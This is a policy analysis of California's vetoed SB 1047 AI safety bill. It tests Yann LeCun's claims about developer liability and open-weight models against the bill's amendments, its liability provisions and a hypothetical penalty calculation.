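# Yann LeCun's claims about liability in California's SB 1047, tested against the bill's text

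## The bill, its path through the legislature and the legal terms

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), proposed in 2024, would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models and let the state's Attorney General sue companies that violated those duties. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no court ever interpreted it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was among its most prominent opponents. Much of his case concerned liability, meaning who has to pay when someone uses an AI model to do serious harm.

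The bill, whose full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, dealt with catastrophic harm from AI. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable models of the day. In the findings that open the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lawmakers warned that AI without proper human control could help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Committee staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the danger came from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

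The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models", which the final text defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. These developers had to guard against "critical harms": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other comparably serious harms. The definition did not cover a convincing fake video or a biased hiring tool.

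Before training a covered model, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol and be able to stop the model from running, which the bill called a "full shutdown". Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. That phrase isn't among the bill's listed definitions, but it means roughly that the model gave significant help to a person who did the damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill would also protect employees who reported dangers and require operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It included plans for CalCompute,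 a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which depended on funding in the state budget.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Its sponsors (in Sacramento, the outside groups that promote a bill and help its author with it) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

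LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio both supported SB 1047. LeCun's employer, Meta, had a stake in the bill. It had built its AI strategy around the Llama models, which outsiders could download and modify, so a rule making developers responsible for modified copies would have affected it more than a company that kept its models to itself. Meta's stake is a reason to check LeCun's claims against the bill's text, but hardly a reason to dismiss them, since Google and OpenAI kept their strongest models closed and also opposed the bill.

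### Open weights, fine-tuning and the kinds of liability

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until they turn inputs into useful outputs. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, or it can publish them. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which people in the SB 1047 debate mostly called "open source". A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded or stop them from making changes. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw a trade-off in open models, which independent experts can inspect but people with bad intentions can alter just as easily.

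Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and it can take far less data than the original training. The committee's staff cited a leaked figure, which they cautioned might be unreliable, that OpenAI originally trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million. With so little data, a hospital can adapt a model to its own records, and someone else can try to train away its refusals to help with a weapon.

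The bill's term for copies and modified versions of a model, including many fine-tuned ones, was "covered model derivative". Much of the dispute concerned what lawyers and lobbyists call downstream misuse, in which the original developer trains and publishes a model, a stranger modifies a copy, and the stranger or someone who gets it later uses it to do harm. Whether the original developer should pay for that harm depends partly on the kind of liability a law imposes.

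California's general rule for accidents is negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes the rule in section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". If a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist, the shopkeeper will probably have to pay. A shopkeeper who put out a sign and dried the floor probably will not have to pay for the same injury. The court compares the defendant's behavior with what a reasonable person would have done.

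Under strict liability, a defendant can't escape liability by showing that it was careful. California applies this rule to dog bites: the owner generally has to pay the victim even if the dog had never bitten anyone and was on a short lead. An AI developer under strict liability would owe damages for whatever its model caused, however careful it had been. Against a negligence claim, its defence would rest mainly on thorough testing and sensible safeguards. From August 2024, SB 1047's standard was "reasonable care", a phrase from negligence law. Earlier versions had asked developers for "reasonable assurance".

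The debate often blurred the difference between civil and criminal penalties. Under civil law, a driver who carelessly dents a parked car owes the owner the cost of repair, which is called damages. A civil penalty is also money, but it goes to a public body, as when a toll agency charges a driver who went through without paying. Neither driver gets a criminal record. Someone who knowingly enters a false income on a tax return, which people sign under penalty of perjury, has committed a crime and can go to prison.

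The 20 March version of SB 1047, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, required a developer that judged its planned model free of hazardous capabilities to certify that judgement under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and an advocate for the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certificates became "statements of compliance" and that the bill created no new criminal liability. Existing law on false documents filed with a public agency still applied, so an executive who knowingly lied to the Attorney General could be prosecuted.

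The final text kept only civil enforcement. The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. For a violation that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million. The duty of care in the final text covered a developer's models and their derivatives, including some derivatives the developer would not have controlled. Press summaries sometimes described the rule too narrowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), for example, said that developers could be liable for harm from models "they directly control".

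### From introduction to veto

The text of SB 1047 changed ten times between February and August, so a claim that was right about the bill in June can be wrong about the September text. Wiener's first version had a slightly different name, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The dates and votes below follow the official history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

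| Date (2024) | Step | The version in a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | Original text, titled "Systems Act" |
| 20 March | Wiener's amendments in the Senate | Developers judge a model's safety before training and certify it under penalty of perjury |
| 8 April | Amendments from Senate Judiciary | Agreed removal of a leftover "in 2024" from the definition of a covered model |
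| 16 April | Wiener's amendments | "Models" replaces "Systems" in the title |
| 30 April and 16 May | Amendments in Senate Appropriations | Last Senate revisions before the floor vote |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 | Text of 16 May |
| 5 June | Wiener's amendments in the Assembly | Text with a $100 million cost test and a "limited duty exemption" |
| 20 June | Amendments from the Assembly privacy committee | Exemption abolished, audits compulsory, shutdown duty narrowed |
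| 3 July | Amendments from Assembly Judiciary | Revisions from the committee with which Wiener had promised to rework enforcement |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations passes the bill, 11–3 | Wiener's main package of concessions announced |
| 19 August | The August package enters the text | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; perjury clause and new regulator dropped |
| 22 August | Amendments on the Assembly floor | Final wording |
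| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 | Text of 22 August |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 | Text of 22 August |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | No law |

The June amendments removed the limited duty exemption. It had let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one, but the developer had to decide this before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22: a company has to train a model to test it, but could not begin training until it knew the result of the test. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the arrangement was confusing. They proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess its risks. Wiener accepted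 this at the committee's hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

The same committee also made audits by outside firms, until then optional, compulsory from 2028 (the final text brought this forward to 2026). It closed a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and treat the copy as an exempt derivative. It eased the bill for people who published open models by removing derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty. The staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and pointed out that the risk assessments resembled what the leading companies already claimed to do.

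Wiener went further towards the critics in the August amendments, changing or removing several of the provisions they disliked most. Besides changing the standard of care and removing the perjury clause, he gave up the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen developers, and moved its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. He also dropped a rule that developers and cloud providers must publish uniform prices. The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or an imminent risk of it, which Calvin presented as an answer to fears of premature enforcement.

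Opposition among legislators grew despite the concessions. Every committee vote on the bill's substance up to 18 June was unanimous. Assembly Judiciary then passed the bill 9–1 and Assembly Appropriations passed it 11–3. In the Senate, one member voted no in May, and nine did when the bill came back.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The objection has some merit, because the Government Operations Agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027 but could not have lowered the $100 million threshold. A dangerous new model costing less would have stayed outside the bill until the Legislature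 acted.

His other main objection was that the bill ignored whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. That describes the design accurately, but Wiener and the sponsors chose it deliberately. They worried about what a very capable model could do in anyone's hands, and a developer cannot know during training who will later use the model or for what.

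In his veto message, Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence. The Legislature did not override the veto. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

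Newsom did not mention liability, open-source models or open-weight models in his veto message. He came closest to discussing liability when he wrote, in support of enforcement, that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but did not say that fear of lawsuits would curtail it. The veto therefore neither supports nor weakens LeCun's claims about liability.

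## What LeCun said about the bill, and when

LeCun attacked SB 1047 mainly in short posts on X, drawing on a view he held before the bill existed. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* covers a 2023 post in which he warned that regulating open AI research would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control of AI. He addressed it to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous". When he posted about Wiener's bill, he repeated this general argument far more than he examined the bill's wording.

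Four press articles are the main record of LeCun's statements about SB 1047. Kelsey Piper's *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (Vox, 2024) quotes the earliest posts. Christiaan Hetzner's *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Fortune, 2024) reproduces a July post in full. Garrison Lovely's *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (The Nation, 15 August 2024) adds another statement. VentureBeat reported an intervention in September, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

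| Date (2024) | What LeCun wrote | Who reports it | Text of the bill at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 June | "Regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation" | Piper | 5 June text, or an earlier one if he posted before that date |
| June, by the 18th | Asks whether the bill will "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" | Piper, Lovely | 5 June text, or that of 16 May if he posted in the first days of the month |
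| Probably June; 15 August at the latest | Says that AI start-ups, and university research on large models, cannot exist unless open-source AI does | Lovely | A text from before the August amendments |
| 12 July | The bill "would essentially kill open source AI and significantly slow down or stop AI innovation" | Hetzner | 3 July text |
| 11 September | Many supporters have a "distorted view" of what AI will soon be able to do | VentureBeat | Final text of 22 August |

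### The June posts

Piper reports in a single sentence that LeCun shared other people's posts, one of which called the bill likely "to destroy California’s fantastic history of technological innovation", and that he "wondered aloud" whether it would mean the end of the state's technology industry. The question is LeCun's own, and Lovely explicitly attributes it to him. Someone else wrote the line about California's history, and LeCun's sharing it shows sympathy but doesn't make it his claim.

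LeCun phrased this as a question, but he had also written that regulating basic technology "will put an end to innovation", so it reads as a prediction, and both journalists treated it as one. Piper also paraphrases another of his objections, that the bill was meant to deal with science-fiction risks.

The statement about start-ups and academic research is harder to date, because Lovely quotes it without saying when LeCun made it. LeCun goes on to say, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," and adds that this "seems pretty apocalyptic" to him. He was probably answering Piper, who had called his posts and those of other critics "apocalyptic comments." That would put the statement in the second half of June or soon after, though this inference rests on one shared word. The exact day matters little to the test, because Lovely's article appeared on the day Wiener announced his August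 concessions, four days before they entered the text.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and had read the bill closely and defended it, reacted very differently to Wiener's amendments of 5 June. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), published the next day, he complained that lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" had bullied Wiener into making concessions. He called the bill "severely weakened", mainly because the new text narrowed the definition of a covered model. Within a few weeks of that post, LeCun was asking whether the bill would destroy the Californian technology industry.

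### The endorsement of Andrew Ng

On 12 July LeCun recommended an "excellent argument" by Andrew Ng, founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, against what he called an "ignominious" regulation. His post included a link, but Hetzner's article does not identify the linked page. It may have been Ng's letter to his readers, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024).

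Ng's letter is more specific than anything LeCun wrote. Ng argued that developers who had to certify their compliance would risk a perjury charge, with fines or even jail, so some would need expensive lawyers and others would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". He also imagined a developer who releases a model with seemingly reasonable safeguards, only for an aggressive prosecutor to persuade a jury a few years later, when opinion about AI has shifted, that they fell short. That objection would apply to almost any law that requires reasonable behaviour. The perjury objection depended on a clause that was still in the bill on 12 July but that Wiener removed in August.

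In an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng had objected to the bill's "hazardous capability" test and argued that it would make the builders of large models liable for what other people did with them, much as if the maker of an electric motor were liable for a bomb that contained one. Whichever letter LeCun meant, he was endorsing an argument based mainly on liability.

On 12 July, the bill's current version was that of 3 July. It kept the "reasonable assurance" standard, but its shutdown duty no longer covered modified copies outside the developer's control. Many critics had said the shutdown duty was what would destroy open source. It is unclear from LeCun's post whether he had that duty or liability in mind, but by July only liability could support much of his claim.

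Three days later, Fortune (2024) named him among the bill's critics and reported that opponents feared liability for models that customers deploy or modify. The article attributes this fear to opponents as a group, so it doesn't establish what LeCun himself said.

### After the August amendments

On 16 August the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Wiener had changed the bill to make it more palatable to the industry. LeCun's next reported statement came almost four weeks later. By then, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies had written to Newsom on 9 September asking him to sign the bill, and Hinton had endorsed their letter the next day.

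LeCun replied on 11 September that many of the bill's supporters had a distorted view because of inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". His reply was a forecast about technology and a judgement about the people who disagreed with it, and it has no bearing on whether a developer would have had to pay for a crime committed by a third party.

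LeCun doesn't mention the amendments in the post, and none of the articles that quote him reports that he withdrew or softened his claims because of them. Anthropic, which had asked for large changes, did change its position, and VentureBeat quotes its conclusion that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

Whether LeCun should have changed his position too depends on what he objected to. Anyone who feared prison for honest mistakes had good reason to relax once the perjury clause was gone, but anyone who objected to making developers pay for other people's misuse had much less, because the bill still let the Attorney General sue after a disaster. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus complained that the amended bill was basically usable only after something really bad had happened, "as a tool to hold companies liable". He exaggerated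 a little, since an imminent threat to public safety would also have allowed a penalty, but he was right that liability made up a larger share of what remained. LeCun was silent about the changes. He may have considered them and decided they missed the point, or he may equally not have looked at them.

LeCun cited no section, definition or duty of the bill in any of the statements in the table. After the veto, Ng published a letter of thanks, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), in which he called LeCun "a powerful advocate for open research and open source" and credited another opponent, Chris Lengerich, with "deep legal analysis". LeCun's part in the campaign seems to have been advocacy rather than legal analysis.

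### Four claims the text can test

To test posts like these against the bill's text, we have to restate them as claims about what the bill would have done. Doing so gives four claims.

The liability claim in the narrow sense is that developers would have had to answer for harm other people did with their models. Of the claims, it has the thinnest record in LeCun's own words. A post on making developers liable for bad uses of products built from their technology circulates under his name, but none of the four articles includes it, so its exact wording and date are unconfirmed. He did endorse Ng, who made the claim repeatedly. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, also made it and tied it to particular provisions. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the group asked Wiener to limit developers' obligations to "instances where developers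 have control", arguing that they would otherwise be liable for "all kinds of downstream uses". The group's version is the one worth testing, because one can check whether the bill contained such a limit.

The claim was somewhat persuasive to anyone who knew the history of the internet. As Sherwood News pointed out, Congress decided in the 1990s that technology companies should usually not be liable for what their users post, and AI companies would have liked similar protection. SB 1047 took the opposite approach to liability.

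LeCun's phrase about "regulating basic technology" makes a different complaint, that the bill would regulate research and development when lawmakers should regulate uses. Ng made the same point in Time, where he accused Wiener of "regulating a general purpose technology rather than applications of that technology". The distinction works less well for the harms in SB 1047 than for a medical device or a hiring tool, which has an identifiable seller and a known purpose. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* asked what the "application" is when a criminal with no regard for the law uses a model to cause massive damage. It agreed that the criminal should be responsible, as should anyone who deploys AI in a risky setting, but didn't accept that this settled the question of the developer's responsibility. Whether LeCun's complaint accurately describes the bill depends on which activities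 triggered its duties and how many researchers would ever have carried out those activities.

In July, LeCun said the bill would "essentially kill" open-source AI, which in practice means that companies would stop publishing the weights of large models. "Essentially" allows for exceptions, but the claim is wrong if most releases would have gone ahead. LeCun didn't explain how the bill would have this effect, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* does, using Meta as an example. Meta probably can't stop people who download a model from fine-tuning away its safeguards, yet the bill could have required Meta to certify that modified versions posed no unreasonable risk. Meta might then have been able to comply only by not publishing the weights.

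Some supporters accepted a limited form of this and saw nothing wrong with it. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. In their letter, the academics likewise welcomed an incentive to withhold open-weight models where the risks were "real and unreasonable". They differ from LeCun on how many models would have posed such risks, and on whether fear of lawsuits would have held back harmless ones as well.

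LeCun's claim about start-ups and universities depends on his claim about open weights. His remark that Meta would be fine suggests the argument: large companies can afford to train their own models and comply with the law, while small companies and academics depend on models that others train and give away. They would suffer if those releases stopped, even if the bill placed no duties on them. The AI Alliance made the same argument when it warned that compliance costs might discourage open releases and deprive smaller companies of "the models they need to build their businesses". The claim fails if open releases would have continued under the bill. Even if they would have stopped, the claim holds only if start-ups and researchers had no adequate substitute, such as older open models or paid access to closed ones.

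### Who answered him

Piper and Lovely both answered LeCun by name. Piper responded to his posts by asking whether they had all read "the same bill". She pointed out that the burdens would fall only on companies that spent $100 million on training a model, and that a developer whose AI caused a mass-casualty event could probably be sued under existing law. For the legal point she relied on Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, who was replying to a post by Ng.

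She also found LeCun's position odd. If he was right that AI poses no catastrophic danger, there would be no catastrophe to sue over, and the bill's authors would merely look silly in ten years. This is a good reply to the claim that damages would ruin the industry. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the cost of protocols, assessments and audits, which developers would have had to pay for whether or not the danger was real. Piper herself said she would find the bill a "pointless burden" if she shared the sceptics' view of the risk.

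Piper conceded more to LeCun's side on open models than he had asked for. She thought a developer who trained a very powerful model to refuse to help with mass murder, then published it, would still have been liable under the bill as it stood in June if someone undid that training and committed the murders. She expected this to discourage some releases, and thought it would be a real loss if excessive caution kept harmless models off the internet.

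Lovely quoted LeCun's warning about start-ups and called it and similar statements "hyperbole". Lovely directed his more detailed corrections, on the shutdown duty and the meaning of "reasonable assurance", at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and at Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose start-up the firm had backed. He answered the claim that the bill would kill California's industry by noting that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a company would have gained nothing by moving its office to Texas. He also cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill and predicted that the stifling of progress critics warned about would "fail to materialize", though the veto left that prediction untested.

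Wiener seems not to have answered LeCun by name. Lovely reports that Wiener denied the bill would do the "apocalyptic" things its critics described. That word comes from LeCun's statement, but Wiener was addressing critics in general. His published letters reply to the start-up investor Y Combinator, to a16z and to members of Congress. In another open letter, quoted in the newsletter From the New World, whose author opposed the bill, Wiener said he had always meant to let start-ups "continue innovating unimpeded" and to put requirements only on large, well-resourced developers.

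Bengio (2024) made much the same case in Fortune on 15 August, in reply to Li. He wrote that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so it would not hamper innovation among start-ups or smaller companies. This answers the objection that the bill regulated start-ups, but LeCun worried that start-ups would run out of free models to build on. A cost threshold doesn't help them if the companies whose models exceed it stop publishing those models.

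The claim about open source had also been answered before LeCun adopted it in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replied to unnamed people on Twitter who said the bill would ban open-source AI, and argued that the shutdown duty reached only the copies a company itself held. That rules out the shutdown duty as a way the bill might have ended open releases, but it doesn't address liability.

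## When a developer would have been liable

To win a case under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties. A developer would not have been liable merely because its model played a part in a disaster. The AI Alliance had asked Wiener to limit developers' obligations to situations they controlled, but the final text has no general limit of that kind. The bill would have added a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code, with definitions in section 22602, developers' duties in section 22603 and remedies in section 22606.

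### The duties and the standard of care

Only a "developer" owed the duties in section 22603. Section 22602(i) defined a developer as anyone who carried out the initial training of a covered model, or who created a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A hospital that adapted a covered model to its own records would almost certainly not have reached those thresholds. A criminal who merely used a covered model would not have been a developer either, and the bill created no new offence for such use.

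Compliance with some duties was a matter of plain fact, such as hiring an auditor each year and reporting a safety incident within 72 hours. The duties that mattered most for liability were more open to interpretation. Before training, a developer had to "take reasonable care" to keep its models and their derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm (section 22603(a)(8)). Before release, it had to assess the model, keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place (section 22603(b)).

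Section 22606(b) lists what a court was to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed that protocol;
- whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk of critical harm.

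These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with a good protocol could still have lost. The comparison with other developers might have mattered a good deal because there are so few of them. If every leading company used the same weak test of whether a model could help with biological weapons, a defendant could have pointed to the others, but the court could still have found them all careless.

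Section 22603(c) is harder to reconcile with this standard. It prohibits a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm, without using the words "reasonable care". This flat prohibition dates from June. Under earlier wording, developers were to "refrain" from such a release, which staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought arguably required a developer only to try its best.

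A developer might have tested a model thoroughly, found nothing and released it, only for it to prove dangerous. The Attorney General could have argued that the unreasonable risk existed on the day of release, even if nobody could have known about it. A court might well have rejected that argument, because lawyers usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by what a sensible person could have foreseen. But the bill's wording didn't rule the argument out, and this is the best support in the text for the fear of liability without fault.

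### Critical harm and what it left out

Section 22602(g)(1) lists four kinds of critical harm, and its wording narrows some of them. Paragraph (A), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is the plainest. Paragraph (B), on cyberattacks, applies only if the model carries out the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it. Using a model to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email would not have met that test.

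Paragraph (C), on models acting with little supervision, applies only if the model's conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a person done it. Paragraph (D), on "other grave harms" of comparable severity, is vague, and the bill doesn't define "mass casualties" either, so a court would have had to interpret both.

Section 22602(g)(2) excludes three kinds of harm from the definition. The first is harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, such as a recipe in a chemistry textbook. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do. The third is harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled. The section does not exclude harm from crimes committed by other people, the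 exclusion that critics of the bill most wanted.

### The lawsuit and what it could recover

The Attorney General could sue under section 22606(a) for "a violation of this chapter". Members of the public could not sue a developer under the bill, although sections 22606(e) and 22608 did not affect their rights under other laws.

The reported penalties of 10 and 30 percent match section 22606(a)(1) of the final text. The percentages apply to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices for cloud computing at the time, so salaries, data and offices don't count. In the March version, according to a summary by Senate Judiciary Committee staff, they applied to the whole cost of developing the model except labour.

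The bill required developers to guard against critical harms, but a penalty did not require one to have occurred. For violations from 2026 onwards, a much smaller injury or loss was enough, as was an imminent threat. If a developer's failure to follow its protocol had caused $5 million of damage, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty, even though the threshold for a critical harm was $500 million.

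The wording of the penalty clause would have helped defendants. It applies to a violation that "causes" harm, while the definition of critical harm uses the broader phrase "caused or materially enabled". A developer's lawyers would surely have argued that the attacker, not the missed safety test, caused the damage. The bill doesn't define "causes", so a court would probably have turned to existing law on when a careless party is liable for someone else's crime.

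The Attorney General could also seek damages. The bill set no ceiling or formula for them and did not specify who would receive the money. The June version mentioned damages "to persons aggrieved", but those words were gone by 3 July. This leaves some doubt about whether the state could have recovered the full loss of, say, a private electricity company, or only losses to the public. Punitive damages were also available under a section of the Civil Code that requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

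Developers could not have avoided this liability through their terms of service. Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A company could have forbidden its customers to plan cyberattacks, but it could not have required them to pay for the harm if its own breach of duty had helped one of them plan an attack. Section 22606(c)(2) would have required courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably set up to limit liability, if those structures would have frustrated recovery.

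### Two developers and one attack

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a user gets precise instructions from a model for an attack on California's power grid, and the attack causes $600 million of damage. An ordinary person could not have found the instructions elsewhere. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations, and the computing power cost $200 million at market prices, so it is a covered model. The damage is large enough to be a critical harm.

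A careful developer might have tested the model for this danger, paid outside experts to try to break its safeguards, fixed the weaknesses they found and followed its own protocol throughout, and the attacker could still have got through. The Attorney General could then have sued, but the penalty and damages under SB 1047 would have been zero if the court found that the developer had taken reasonable care and that no unreasonable risk was apparent at release. The developer would still have paid its own lawyers, because the bill let the Attorney General recover legal fees but had no matching clause for a developer that won.

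If a careless developer had written the same tests into its protocol but skipped them to meet a release date, it would have violated section 22603(a)(4), which required developers to implement their protocols as written, and probably the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards too. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of $200 million, or $20 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $60 million, for a later one. If the court had held the developer responsible for the whole loss, damages could have reached $600 million, bringing the total to $620 million for a first violation or $660 million for a later one, before any punitive damages or legal fees.

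The damages in this example are 30 times the first-violation penalty. Public discussion of the bill often focused on the 10 and 30 percent figures, but for a disaster of this size, those penalties would be a small part of what the developer owed.

The bill's text doesn't specify whether several breaches behind one disaster count as one violation or several. If a court had counted three, the penalties could have been 10, 30 and 30 percent, or $140 million in total. But the developer could have owed less, because the Attorney General would have had to connect the skipped tests to the damage. If the tests would have found nothing, a court could have concluded that skipping them made no difference.

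### What the earlier versions required

LeCun made most of his statements before August, and several of these rules were different then. This report compares his claims mainly with the California Legislature's text of 3 July, which was current when he wrote that the bill would essentially kill open-source AI. That text no longer contained two of the provisions that critics attacked most.

| Rule | Earlier wording | Final text | When it changed |
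|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", with four considerations for the court | August |
| Test of danger | "Hazardous capability" | Unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm | June, with "materially" added in August |
| Limited duty exemption | Developers could certify their way out of most duties | No exemption | June |
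| Officer's signature | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance | August |
| Civil penalty | For any violation from 2026 | Only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat | August |
| Court order to stop or change something | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For any violation | August |

The July text defines "reasonable assurance" only by stating that it does not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer's protocol had to provide this assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk. "Reasonable care", which replaced it, concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, and courts have applied it in negligence cases for well over a century. The change probably helped defendants, but it's hard to tell how much, because both versions tolerated some risk and no court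 had the chance to decide how much assurance would have been reasonable.

Smaller wording changes in August also narrowed the bill. Under the July text, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text replaced this with "will cause or materially enable". Many tools can enable a crime in some small way, so "materially" gave a developer a real argument in cases where its model had been only a minor convenience. The August changes also added an exclusion for harm unconnected with the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

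"Hazardous capability" had meant the ability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that comparing the difficulty of causing harm with and without the model could produce absurd results. They pointed out that the bill might not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

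They replaced the comparison with an exclusion for publicly available information, which they called imperfect. The exclusion would in effect give advanced AI some of the legal protection that websites have, and it did not account for the possibility that the information online had itself come from another advanced model. The final wording refers to an "ordinary person" and requires a source other than a covered model or derivative, which at least partly addresses both problems.

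The August changes to enforcement, which are easy to misread, limited civil penalties. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, repeated TechCrunch's report that the Attorney General had previously been able to sue for negligence before a catastrophe. That was true of civil penalties. Under the July text, the careless developer in the example above could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million even if no attack had ever occurred. Under the final text, it would have faced none unless the violation had created an imminent threat. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) accurately describes the change as a limit on civil penalties.

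The final text, however, loosened the limits on court orders. Under the July version, a judge could have ordered a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text dropped both the list of orders and that condition. It let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for a violation, which means an order to do or stop doing something, or a ruling on what the law requires. So the Attorney General could have gone to court over a missing protocol before the model had hurt anyone, and a judge would have decided whether an order was justified.

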